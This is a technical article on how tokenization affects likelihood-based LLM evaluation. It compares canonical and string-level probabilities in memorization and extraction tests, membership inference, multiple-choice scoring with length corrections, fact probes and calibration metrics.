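US copyright law raises separate questions about a model's outputs and about the model itself. For outputs, the frequency of copying matters, and a text that takes thousands of prompts to reproduce may pose little practical risk. But Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that a model could also count as an infringing copy if its parameters encode a substantial part of a work, even if nobody could extract the text. Assessing outputs therefore requires the probability that the model generates the text, while assessing the model itself requires evidence that this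 probability is too high for a text that was not in the training data.

### What the tests count in tokens

Almost every setting in these tests is a number of tokens, and each has a string-level counterpart.

| Part of the test | Usual setting | String-level counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the suffix | 50 tokens | A fixed number of characters |
| Exact match | The same tokens | The same characters |
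| Probability | One token sequence | The sum over all sequences that spell the suffix |
| Sampling rule | The 40 most likely tokens | The same rule, applied to every sequence in the sum |
| Near-verbatim match | Up to 5 token edits | A limit on character edits |

If $x$ is the prefix, $y$ the suffix and $p_{40}$ the probability under the sampling rule, the string-level extraction probability is

$$p_{\text{str}}(y\mid x)=\sum_{t\text{ decodes to }y}p_{40}(t\mid\tau(x))$$

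(To count every output that begins with the suffix, the sum would also need sequences whose last token runs past its end.)

The sampling rule can make the gap smaller by removing non-canonical tokens that are not among the 40 most likely. It can also make the gap larger, because it gives the whole canonical sequence a probability of zero if any of its tokens is outside the top 40. If the excluded token belongs to a word that the model prefers to split differently, the string-level probability can still be positive. Canonical sequences often get a probability of zero when the model has not memorized the text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages that postdate its training data, and 89.6% of the 50-token suffixes scored exactly zero.

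Some tests already use characters for some steps. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues start a new test passage every 10 characters in a book and report the share of the book's characters that extracted passages cover. Some passages therefore start in the middle of a word, which can change the tokens at the start of the prefix. The effect should be small, since most tokenizers split text at spaces first, so later words get their usual tokens.

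In *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model the first 100 characters of each example from its fine-tuning data and counted how many words of the continuation it got right in a row. Using characters and words instead of tokens makes the match independent of tokenization, but a cut after 100 characters can fall inside a token and cause the model to assign a low probability to a continuation it has memorized.

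An evaluator can easily compare generated text with the original character by character, as long as the model generates enough text. In one experiment, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues had a model repeat 50-token passages. They generated 55 tokens in case the model split the same text into more tokens. They then cut the output to the original's length in characters and compared the two.

### Why memorized text should have a small gap

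At a threshold of 0.1%, a passage with a canonical probability of 0.05% would count as extracted on the marginal score only if its canonical share is at most half.

No published study seems to have recomputed extraction rates after summing over tokenizations, so nobody knows how many passages would cross the threshold. There is reason to expect few, because a model memorizes a passage through training, which presents only the canonical tokenization. Training should therefore have raised the probability of those particular tokens, so the canonical tokenization's share of the passage's total probability should be close to 1. This is an inference from how training works rather than from measurements of memorized text.

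A passage with an extraction probability of 0.1% has a log-likelihood of about −10 bits, or an average probability of 87% per token. Chirkova and colleagues found that the average gap between marginal and canonical log-likelihoods was at most 2% of the log-likelihood. If that held for memorized passages, the gap at the 0.1% threshold would be at most 0.2 bits, and the marginal probability would be at most 15% higher than the canonical one. Only passages with canonical probabilities between about 0.087% and 0.1% could then cross the threshold.

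A model that departs from the canonical tokenization is also likely to stop reproducing the passage. Zheng and colleagues found that base models consistently fail to continue non-canonically tokenized text fluently. Extraction tests mostly use base models, so a non-canonical token early in the suffix should make the rest of the memorized text less likely.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, came close to testing the inference directly. They studied the passages that the Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, reproduce exactly from a 32-token prefix. Some of these passages were rare in the training data, and the models might have memorized them because the same text was common there under other tokenizations. If so, rare passages with many near-identical copies in the data should have been memorized more often, but the correlation was neutral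 or negative. The researchers concluded that a rare token sequence is less likely to be memorized if it is a different tokenization of a common string.

That result suggests that models memorize token sequences rather than strings of characters, as a canonical share near 1 requires. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the count of near-identical copies allowed small differences in characters, so it included different wordings as well as different tokenizations. A deterministic tokenizer also rarely splits the same text in two ways, except at the edges of the text.

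#### Names, code and rare words

The inference is most likely to fail on rare words, because they account for most of the gap in ordinary text. They are also common in memorized text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained a 20-million-parameter model past its capacity and found that it memorized examples more strongly when they contained more rare words. The examples with the rarest words were in Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew and Greek, and the model had memorized all of them. The study did not measure canonical shares, so it doesn't show whether the gaps on these texts were large.

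A single word could put a memorized passage below the 0.1% threshold, which allows a loss of 10 bits. If the word had a canonical share of 47%, as "tongueless" does in Gemma, the canonical score would fall by 1.1 bits. With a share of 0.04%, like that of "Hypnopaturist", it would fall by 11 bits, and the passage would be below the threshold even if the model gave every other word a probability of 1. Such low shares seem unlikely in memorized text, though, because the model would have to reproduce the word's spelling without reproducing the tokens it was trained on.

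Names probably follow the same pattern. If a name already occurs in the prefix, the model can copy its tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues found that models usually reuse a tokenization within a text. An unusual name that first appears in the suffix is riskier, and this is the typical case in a privacy test, where the evaluator hopes the model won't produce the name or address.

Code is more prone to measurement errors because its indentation and line breaks can be tokenized in many ways. Prashanth and colleagues found that much of the code that models reproduce is web-page boilerplate or follows a template, such as a numbered list of values. A model can complete a template it has never seen, so it can assign the characters high probability without having seen those exact tokens. For such code, the canonical share could be lower than for a memorized paragraph of a novel. However, a reproduced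 template is poor evidence of memorization under either score.

The inference also assumes that nobody has trained the model to forget the passage. Unlearning methods can directly lower the canonical probability but affect other tokenizations less, so a gap that was small before unlearning may be larger afterwards.

Even if the gaps are larger than expected, they should rarely change whether strongly memorized text counts as memorized. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* tested a different change, placing a retrieved document before the prefix. It scored 32-token suffixes of 50,000 web passages with three open models, using a threshold of −16 nats, or a probability of about one in 9 million. The extra document moved some passages across the threshold in each direction, but most of these had started close to it, and passages far from it almost never crossed.

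### Thresholds from text the model has not seen

High probability alone does not show memorization, because a good model can predict some text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues give an extreme example. Their test searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a given quotation, and the quotation counts as memorized if it has more tokens than the prompt. With a slightly relaxed criterion, Llama 2 13B counted as having memorized a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The remark had 23 tokens and the prompt 22, so one more token in the prompt would have reversed the result.

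Their remedy is to score comparable text from outside the training data in the same way and set the threshold from those scores. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024, after its training cutoff. With greedy decoding and 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training suffixes, against a false-positive rate of 1.84% from the controls. About 24% of the apparent extraction could therefore be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, it reproduced 0.74% of the training suffixes and only one control suffix, which turned out to be in the training data.

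The threshold for extraction probabilities depends on how many false positives the evaluator will accept. With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score, which a training passage has to exceed. The threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and 0.0000089 for 50-token suffixes.

Other tokenizations can make little difference at a threshold of 0.95. A 10-token suffix with a canonical probability of 0.90 would exceed it only if other tokenizations of the same text held more than half of the remaining probability. They could make more difference at a threshold of 0.0000089, but summing over tokenizations also raises the probabilities of the controls.

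#### Books

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a newer book by the same author. They first removed quotations of older works from the newer book. (*Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven".) They then set the threshold for the older book at the highest score of any 50-token suffix in the newer one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21.

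By this standard, the model had memorized 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but practically none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Raising each threshold by a factor of 100,000 lowered the first three figures to 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6%.

The argument that memorized text has a canonical share near 1 is weaker at these thresholds. A 50-token suffix with a probability of 10^−21 has a geometric mean probability of only 38% per token, so the model assigns substantial probability to other text and may also assign some to other tokenizations of the same text. A gap of 2% of the log-likelihood would be 1.4 bits at 10^−21 and 1.8 bits at 10^−27, which would multiply the probabilities by 2.6 and 3.5.

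If an evaluator applied the larger of these corrections to the book but not to its control, every suffix within a factor of 3.5 below the threshold would count as memorized. For *The Da Vinci Code*, whose threshold is 10^−21, the correction is a factor of 2.6. The book's memorized share falls by about 2.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the threshold. If the rate is similar just below the threshold, the correction would add about one point to the 68.5%, which is too little to affect the claim that the model has memorized much of the book.

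The scores of individual passages could change more. A gap between token-level and string-level likelihood as large as GPT-2's on the Robert Boulter passage would raise a suffix's probability from 10^−22 to above a threshold of 10^−21. In a lawsuit or privacy complaint about one short passage near the threshold, the choice of score could decide the result.

Scoring the controls the same way removes most of this problem, because only the difference between the gaps then matters. If memorized passages have smaller gaps than unseen text, as inferred, summing over tokenizations will slightly lower the estimate of memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also round each threshold up to the next power of ten. This puts the threshold up to a factor of 10 above the highest control score, which leaves room for a small rise in that score.

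An evaluator who sums over tokenizations must use the same method and the same number of tokenizations for the book and control sets. The estimated sums are usually too low, and a method that finds more of the sum for the book than for the control would create a false difference between them.

The quality of the controls matters far more than tokenization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 Wikipedia control passages were in the training data. At the strictest false-positive rate, removing them raised the estimated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%, because those 12 passages had set the threshold.

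#### Memorized but not extractable

If a model has a 10^−21 probability of producing a text, someone would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore call a text extractably memorized only if it beats the controls and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

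If attempts are limited to 100,000, a suffix needs a probability of at least 0.00003. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this threshold, although the model has memorized 68.5% of the book. Copyright claims about outputs would rest on the 12.3% figure, and claims about the model itself would rest on the 68.5% figure.

The limit on attempts is a fixed threshold, so control texts can't offset the gap. But the correction is small. A gap of 2% of the log-likelihood would be 0.3 bits. Given how quickly the extractable share changes with the threshold, that would add less than half a percentage point to the 12.3%.

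### Near-verbatim extraction

An exact-match test misses copies with a changed comma or a missing word. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal article, points out that a model may memorize many near-exact variants of a text and spread its probability over them. Near-verbatim extraction adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a set distance of the true suffix.

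For the *Gatsby* passage, the three near matches, with probabilities of 14.8%, 14.3% and 6.7%, together raise the extraction probability to at least 35.8%. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* uses a beam search to find such continuations and compute a lower bound on the total probability of near matches. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. With OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, near-verbatim extraction succeeded for 2.57% of passages and exact extraction for 1.42%.

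This method includes few other tokenizations of the true suffix because its set contains only continuations with exactly as many tokens as the suffix. A different tokenization of a 50-token suffix usually has more than 50 tokens, so the complete sequence cannot be in the set.

The first 50 tokens of such a sequence may still be close enough to count. This depends on how the evaluator measures distance:

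- Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences have different tokens. Splitting one token in two shifts all later tokens by one position, so nearly all of them stop matching. With a limit of five, only a split near the end of the suffix can count.
- Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. One split costs three edits, two at the split and one for the token that no longer fits at the end. Two splits usually cost six, which is over a limit of five.

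A Levenshtein limit of five therefore admits sequences with one split token, although they lack the suffix's last token. This may capture a good part of the missing probability, since Pohl and colleagues found much of the non-canonical probability on such sequences. The limit still excludes the great majority of possible tokenizations. An evaluator could avoid the problem by decoding each continuation and measuring edits in characters.

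Counting edits in tokens also gives very different changes the same weight, since replacing a comma and replacing a whole word each count as one edit. Five small changes in a page of a novel hardly matter for copyright. When the concern is privacy, an exact match on a phone number's characters is a better test than a near match on tokens, because one wrong digit makes the number useless.

Some developers use a looser measure. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, scores long continuations with Rouge-L, which measures the overlap between two texts. Its tests used prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens and found no verbatim memorization, even for text that had appeared 128 times in training.

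### How much text 50 tokens cover

A 50-token suffix covers about 220 characters of English web text with Qwen3.8's tokenizer. The length varies between tokenizers, partly because their vocabularies differ in size. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabulary sizes of 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

The effect of vocabulary size depends on the kind of text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared Arabic tokenizers with vocabularies of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The larger vocabularies needed considerably fewer tokens for Arabic text but only slightly fewer for mathematics and code. A 50-token memorization test would therefore cover considerably more Arabic text with a large vocabulary than with a small one, but almost the same amount of code.

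Fixing the suffix length in tokens can change a comparison between models whose tokens differ in length. Suppose two hypothetical models have memorized a passage equally well, at 0.05 bits per character, but 50 tokens cover 220 characters for one and 175 for the other. The longer suffix takes 11 bits and has a probability of 0.05%. The shorter one takes 8.75 bits and has a probability of 0.23%. At a threshold of 0.1%, only the model with the shorter tokens appears to have memorized the passage.

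The difference of 2.25 bits is more than ten times the 0.2-bit gap estimated for a passage at this threshold. Anyone comparing extraction rates across models should therefore fix the length in characters before considering the sum over tokenizations. The evaluator can avoid splitting a token by ending each prefix and suffix at the token boundary nearest to the chosen length. Controls scored with the same model partly correct for the difference, because their suffixes are also long or short.

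#### Early experiments on vocabulary size

Vocabulary size may also affect how much a model memorizes. In *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021) trained small models with byte-pair vocabularies of different sizes and measured memorization in three ways.

In the first experiment, sentence pairs had random labels, which a model can only learn by memorizing them. One type of model learned about 87% of the labels with a vocabulary of 611 tokens and more than 98% with 18,336. The second experiment showed that as the vocabulary grew, an outsider could more easily use the model's loss to tell training examples from others. In the third, models were trained on millions of questions with answers and then prompted with the questions. Models with larger vocabularies, up to 20,776 tokens, recovered more of the answers.

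A larger vocabulary gives a model more parameters, but the pattern remained when Kharitonov and colleagues held the number of parameters roughly constant. It also appeared with random strings, so removing redundancy from natural text could not explain it. To test the effect of vocabulary size alone, they randomly replaced each token with one of two copies, such as "cat1" or "cat2". This enlarged the vocabulary without shortening the text, and at first it made memorization worse. They concluded that shorter sequences were the main cause, since they leave a model fewer tokens to relate to one another.

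These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The models had at most 12 layers and trained for dozens or hundreds of passes over small datasets, and current vocabularies are about ten times as large as the largest in the experiments. The results also concern how the tokenizer affects training, and summing over tokenizations afterwards can't undo that effect.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a text was in the training data, without requiring the model to reproduce it. The simplest method computes the model's loss on the text and classifies it as training data if the loss is below a threshold. As in extraction tests, the choice between canonical and marginal probability matters for texts near the threshold, and comparison with similar texts from outside the training data limits the effect.

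Min-K% Prob, which *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) lists among attacks on language models, depends more closely on individual tokens because it scores a text by its least likely ones. If the model assigns more probability to a different split of a rare word, the word's canonical tokens get low probabilities and can dominate the score. The method may then miss a training text. A sum over tokenizations gives only one probability for the whole text, so a string-level version would need to score the least likely characters or words instead.

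A tokenizer can also reveal something about its training data without any likelihoods. One attack the paper describes counts how many of a dataset's distinctive tokens are in the vocabulary. A high count is evidence that the developer used the dataset to build the tokenizer, but not that the language model memorized any of it.

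## Scoring answers to test knowledge

A memorization test compares a probability with a threshold, while most likelihood-based knowledge tests compare the likelihoods of different answers to the same question. In these comparisons between answers, tokenization can change the result only if it affects one answer more than another.

### Cloze form and letter form

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for multiple-choice tests, describes two ways to present a question. Its example is a school science question about whether the Earth's core is mainly basalt, iron, magma or quartz.

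In cloze form, the prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:" but not the options. The evaluator appends each option in turn, computes the probability of its full text, and picks the most probable one. Each option is scored without the others in the prompt, so this form doesn't work for an option such as "none of the above". In letter form, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters.

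When models answer multiple-choice questions by letter, the choice of tokenization hardly matters, and all the answers have the same length. In most vocabularies a letter and the space before it form one token, and the only alternative is a separate space followed by the letter. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested six models in this format with one worked example in the prompt. The models put nearly 100% of their probability on the listed letters. If the four letter tokens hold 99%, all other output, including other tokenizations of the letters, shares the remaining 1%. Summing over tokenizations could then change which letter scores highest only if the top two were within a percentage point of each other.

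But letter form works only for models that can match an answer to its label, and small base models often can't. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared scoring setups on 26 models with 2 billion parameters, at several points in their training. A good setup had to give scores that rose steadily with training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. When two setups differed only in answer form, cloze form did better 76% of the time and letter form 20%. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Developers of small models therefore have good reason to keep scoring full answers, and tokenization can affect those scores.

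### A reversal

Suppose one answer has a canonical probability of 0.06 and another has 0.04. The first consists of ordinary words and has a canonical share close to 1. The second has a canonical share of 0.474, Gemma's figure for "tongueless".

| Answer | Canonical probability | Canonical share | Marginal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.06 | about 1 | 0.060 |
| Second | 0.04 | 0.474 | 0.084 |

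The first answer leads by 0.58 bits on the canonical score, but the second has the higher marginal score because counting its other tokenizations adds 1.08 bits. The second answer can overtake the first only if its canonical tokenization holds less than two-thirds of its total probability. If that share were 0.9, the second answer's marginal probability would be only 0.044, too low to overtake the first.

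GPT-2's results on Wikipedia showed that shares that low are rare. A reversal is most likely when one option contains an unusual technical word, such as a drug name, and its closest rival doesn't.

### Two experiments with other tokenizations

Geh and colleagues tested whether sampling other tokenizations leads to better answers. They used 1,000 randomly chosen questions each from HellaSwag (continuing a passage), Social IQa (everyday social situations) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). They estimated each answer's marginal probability with look-ahead importance sampling.

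They tuned the number of sampled tokenizations on a separate set of 1,000 questions. They drew 256 tokenizations per answer, measured the accuracy of smaller random subsets, and kept the subset size with the highest average accuracy. The table shows the accuracy on the test questions.

| Dataset | Model | Canonical | Sampled | Tokenizations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama 2 7B | 59.6% | 60.4% | 41 |
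| HellaSwag | Gemma 2B | 54.7% | 55.8% | 256 |
| HellaSwag | Mamba 130M | 32.4% | 31.6% | 256 |
| Social IQa | Llama 2 7B | 44.1% | 45.4% | 238 |
| Social IQa | Gemma 2B | 48.7% | 48.9% | 140 |
| Social IQa | Mamba 130M | 39.1% | 40.9% | 256 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 2 7B | 30.8% | 33.1% | 7 |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma 2B | 30.2% | 31.0% | 163 |
| OpenBookQA | Mamba 130M | 16.6% | 22.3% | 1 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the nine cases, but this is not evidence that the true marginal is a better score. For these texts, the marginal is almost identical to the canonical probability, so Geh and colleagues expected the two methods to end up choosing the same answers. They observed the gain before the estimate had converged, and they tuned the sample size for accuracy rather than for closeness to the marginal.

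With only a few samples, the method is a different scoring rule from string-level likelihood, though it may well be a useful one. It gives an answer some credit for tokens that match only its beginning. In the toy example, a look-ahead draw of [cab] returned 0.35 instead of 0.20 because it also counted [c] and [ca], which may lead to other text.

The largest gain, Mamba's on OpenBookQA, may be nothing more than noise. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the canonical score of 16.6% is well below that. Adding random noise to a score that does worse than chance moves its accuracy up towards chance, and the best sample size here was a single random draw. Llama 2 started above 25%, so this explanation doesn't fit its gain as easily. Still, an accuracy of 31% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the gain was 2.3. (Using the same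 questions for both scores probably makes the comparison more precise than that.)

Geh and colleagues also mixed canonical and non-canonical scores in adjustable proportions. For Llama 2 on OpenBookQA, the tuned mixture gave the canonical score a weight of only 2% and reached 34.0% accuracy. In the true marginal, by contrast, the canonical tokenization has nearly all the probability. The mixture's result is good evidence that non-canonical tokenizations contain information about the right answer, but it doesn't test the marginal.

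Pohl and colleagues left the canonical tokenization out of the sum and ranked answers by non-canonical probability alone, using 250 questions each from OpenBookQA, ARC (school science) and MedMCQA (medicine). The table gives results for their two estimates of this probability, the lower bound and importance sampling.

| Model | Dataset | Canonical | Non-canonical, lower bound | Non-canonical, importance sampling |
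|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | ARC | 93.4% | 81.1% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | OpenBookQA | 84.0% | 67.5% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedMCQA | 67.9% | 51.9% | 43.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | ARC | 68.6% | 61.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | MedMCQA | 36.6% | 39.0% | 40.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | MedMCQA | 29.0% | 31.3% | 31.7% |

An accuracy of 81.1% is surprisingly high for token sequences that ordinary training never includes. Both figures estimate the same quantity on the same questions, so the drop to 52.8% comes from the estimation method. An evaluator who used only importance sampling could easily conclude that Gemma's non-canonical probabilities contain much less information than they do.

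Both Llama 2 models did better on MedMCQA without the canonical tokenization. Medical vocabulary might explain this, since rare terms tend to have lower canonical shares, but the other Llama results don't show such a gain. With 250 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so the evidence is weak.

Together, the two studies indicate that non-canonical tokenizations carry information about which answer is right, though usually less than the canonical one does. Neither study shows that scoring with the exact marginal selects more correct answers, and on ordinary test questions it should nearly always select the same answers as scoring with the canonical tokenization.

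Llama 2 7B's canonical score on OpenBookQA was 30.8% in one study and 49.8% in the other, a difference about eight times as large as the gain from sampling other tokenizations. The choice of questions could explain a few points of this difference, but most of it probably comes from the prompt or the scoring method.

### Correcting for length

Raw scores favour short answers, so evaluators often divide the log probability by the number of tokens, characters or bytes in the answer. They can also subtract an unconditional baseline, which is the answer's log probability after a bare prompt such as "Answer:". The difference measures how much the question raised the answer's probability.

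These corrections can disagree. Suppose a common phrase has 2 tokens and 10 bytes and takes 8 bits after the question, or 10 bits after the bare prompt. A rare word has 4 tokens and 12 bytes, and takes 12 bits after the question and 20 after the bare prompt. (The numbers are invented.)

| Score | Common phrase | Rare word | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 8 | 12 | Phrase |
| Bits per token | 4 | 3 | Rare word |
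| Bits per byte | 0.8 | 1.0 | Phrase |
| Bits saved by the question | 2 | 8 | Rare word |

The rare word has the best per-token score partly because the tokenizer splits it into four tokens. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a blog post from the group behind LM Evaluation Harness, points out that two models could give every string the same likelihood and still get different per-token scores. The package doesn't report per-token scores because its designers want every task to be independent of tokenization. Its raw score isn't fully independent of tokenization either, because it uses only the canonical one.

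Dividing an answer's probability after the question by an unconditional baseline, its probability after a bare prompt, can cancel the marginal gap. If the second answer in the reversal example has a canonical share of 0.474 in both contexts, summing over tokenizations multiplies both probabilities by 2.1, so their ratio stays the same and the reversal disappears. The cancellation is only partial if the question changes the canonical share.

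The choice of correction greatly affects accuracy. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) compared three scores for the largest GPT-3 model, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Raw probability | Average per token | Unconditional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC, easier questions | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

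No scoring method is best on every dataset. When Holtzman and colleagues ignored the OpenBookQA questions and chose the answer with the highest baseline probability, only 10.6% of the answers were right. The wrong options in that dataset evidently tend to be more common phrases than the right ones, which lowers raw scores and may explain why Mamba did worse than chance. An evaluator who saw only GPT-3's raw score of 33.2% would seriously underestimate what it knew.

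Gu and colleagues also found, in 15 base models, that the best correction depends on the dataset. For every model, the unconditional baseline gave the best accuracy on OpenBookQA, while dividing by the number of characters gave the best accuracy on HellaSwag. Their standard therefore sets the correction separately for each dataset.

Correcting for length can also go too far. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length often creates a bias towards long answers, and proposed a score based on an explicit assumption about typical answer length. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested length normalization and the baseline on models that take both images and text as input. Both methods helped when the correct answer was the shorter one and hurt when it was the longer one,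 so the average gains were small or negative.

Switching between cloze and letter form can also change how models compare. Gu and colleagues collected published results on the harder ARC questions. Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by 0.8 points (60.2% to 59.4%) in a source that used cloze form, and by 11 points (78.6% to 67.6%) in one that used letters. Qian and colleagues compared two setups that differed in five choices, including the form and the length correction. Six Norwegian models ranked in largely opposite orders under the two setups, with a rank correlation of −0.6, and the training data that looked best under one looked worst under the other.

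### Competition between wordings

A model may know the right answer but give more probability to different words for it. In one question from Holtzman and colleagues' paper, a person wants to get fully under water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is also right but isn't on the list. That leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath", and a wrong option such as "puddle" may score higher. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition.

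Summing over tokenizations doesn't combine the probabilities of "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath", because they are different strings. Wording can also affect probability much more than tokenization does. GPT-3 assigned a log probability of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" as the reason for a bar closing, and about −20 to "it was 3:30AM". With natural logarithms, the probabilities differ by a factor of about 55, compared with 2.1 for the tokenizations of "tongueless".

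Holtzman and colleagues recommend the unconditional baseline as a remedy. "Whirlpool bath" is improbable after almost any prompt, so dividing its score by its general probability offsets its rarity. They argue that competition between wordings is the main reason raw scores do badly, and they tested this on questions about causes and effects. They scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each of two possible reasons, rather than scoring the two reasons after "The bar closed because". This removes the competition because there is only one string to score.

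If competition had been lowering raw scores, reversing the sentences should have raised them. Scores rose for three of the four GPT-2 models but only one of the four GPT-3 models, and the largest GPT-3 model's score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which would hide some of the benefit. Even so, these results give rather mixed support for the competition explanation, whatever the practical value of the baseline.

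Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to tell when competition can't change the answer. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35, and all other outputs share the remaining 0.10. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be chosen. In general, competition can't change the answer if its lead is larger than the total probability outside the listed options. The same test covers tokenization, because the remaining 0.10 also includes the non-canonical tokenizations of the options. The test is inconclusive for the reversal example, where the lead is 0.02 and the probability outside the two answers is 0.90.

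Listing the answer options in the prompt raises their total probability. For instruction-tuned models given two worked examples, Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated that competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers. But accuracy didn't always rise with the probability on the options. An older GPT-3 model and OPT 30B, both trained only to predict text, were most accurate when the prompt left out the options, even though they then gave the options the least probability. The two strongest models were most accurate when the prompt included the options, and correcting their scores with the unconditional baseline usually lowered accuracy. All six models are now old, but the results are a reason not to assume that a correction suited to base models also suits instruction-tuned ones.

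### Fact probes

Some tests of factual knowledge have no list of options. LAMA, a probe from 2019, used sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked how highly the model ranked the correct word among its whole vocabulary. It allowed only single-token answers, partly because the models of the time filled one masked position at a time.

Restricting answers to single tokens made the choice between canonical and marginal probability nearly irrelevant, but it also made the test easier. Only common names are single tokens, so the probe left out obscure people and places. Two models with different vocabularies would also be tested on different facts, unless the evaluator kept only the answers that were single tokens in both.

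Later probes accept answers of several tokens and have to combine the tokens' probabilities. *LUMOS* (2026) takes their geometric mean and averages it over all questions. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the answer's probability is conditioned on both the question and the reasoning. Like other per-token scores, the geometric mean depends on the tokenizer. An answer with a total probability of 1/64 scores 0.125 if it has two tokens and 0.25 if it has three. Rare names, which the single-token rule excluded, are the answers most likely to have a low canonical share.

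An answer's probability is also hard to interpret as a measure of knowledge without comparing it with the probabilities of other answers. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model divides its next-token probability among competing continuations, many of which may be correct. After "A computer is not an", a small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, although the statement is true, because roughly 50 other words were also plausible. After "A computer is an", it gave "airplane" a probability of 0.00003. On its own, the first probability seems to show that the model lacks the knowledge, but it is about 170 times the second. For a question with one correct answer, an evaluator can make a similar comparison by scoring wrong answers of the same kind, such as other Italian cities for Dante's birthplace.

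## Calibration of string probabilities

Evaluators who treat an answer's probability as a measure of confidence need that probability to be correct, whereas ranking answers requires only their order, which most marginal gaps don't change.

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which it assigns a confidence of 0.7 are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of a set of answers and is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated if 70% of its answers are right, although nobody could tell from its confidence which ones are wrong.

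The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 65% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

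Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and a model can get an ECE near zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. Many studies therefore add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Another common measure is AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences and is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

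Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They note that people who use a chatbot see only its text, so a statement like "I am 80% sure" matters more to them than token probabilities. The choice between token-level and string-level likelihood affects confidence only where a researcher or a program reads the probabilities directly.

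### The event behind the number

When a model answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, the probability of that answer can mean three things. The canonical probability is the probability of producing one particular token sequence, and the marginal probability is the probability of producing the text "Paris" by any token sequence. The probability of producing any text with that meaning is a further sum over all the wordings.

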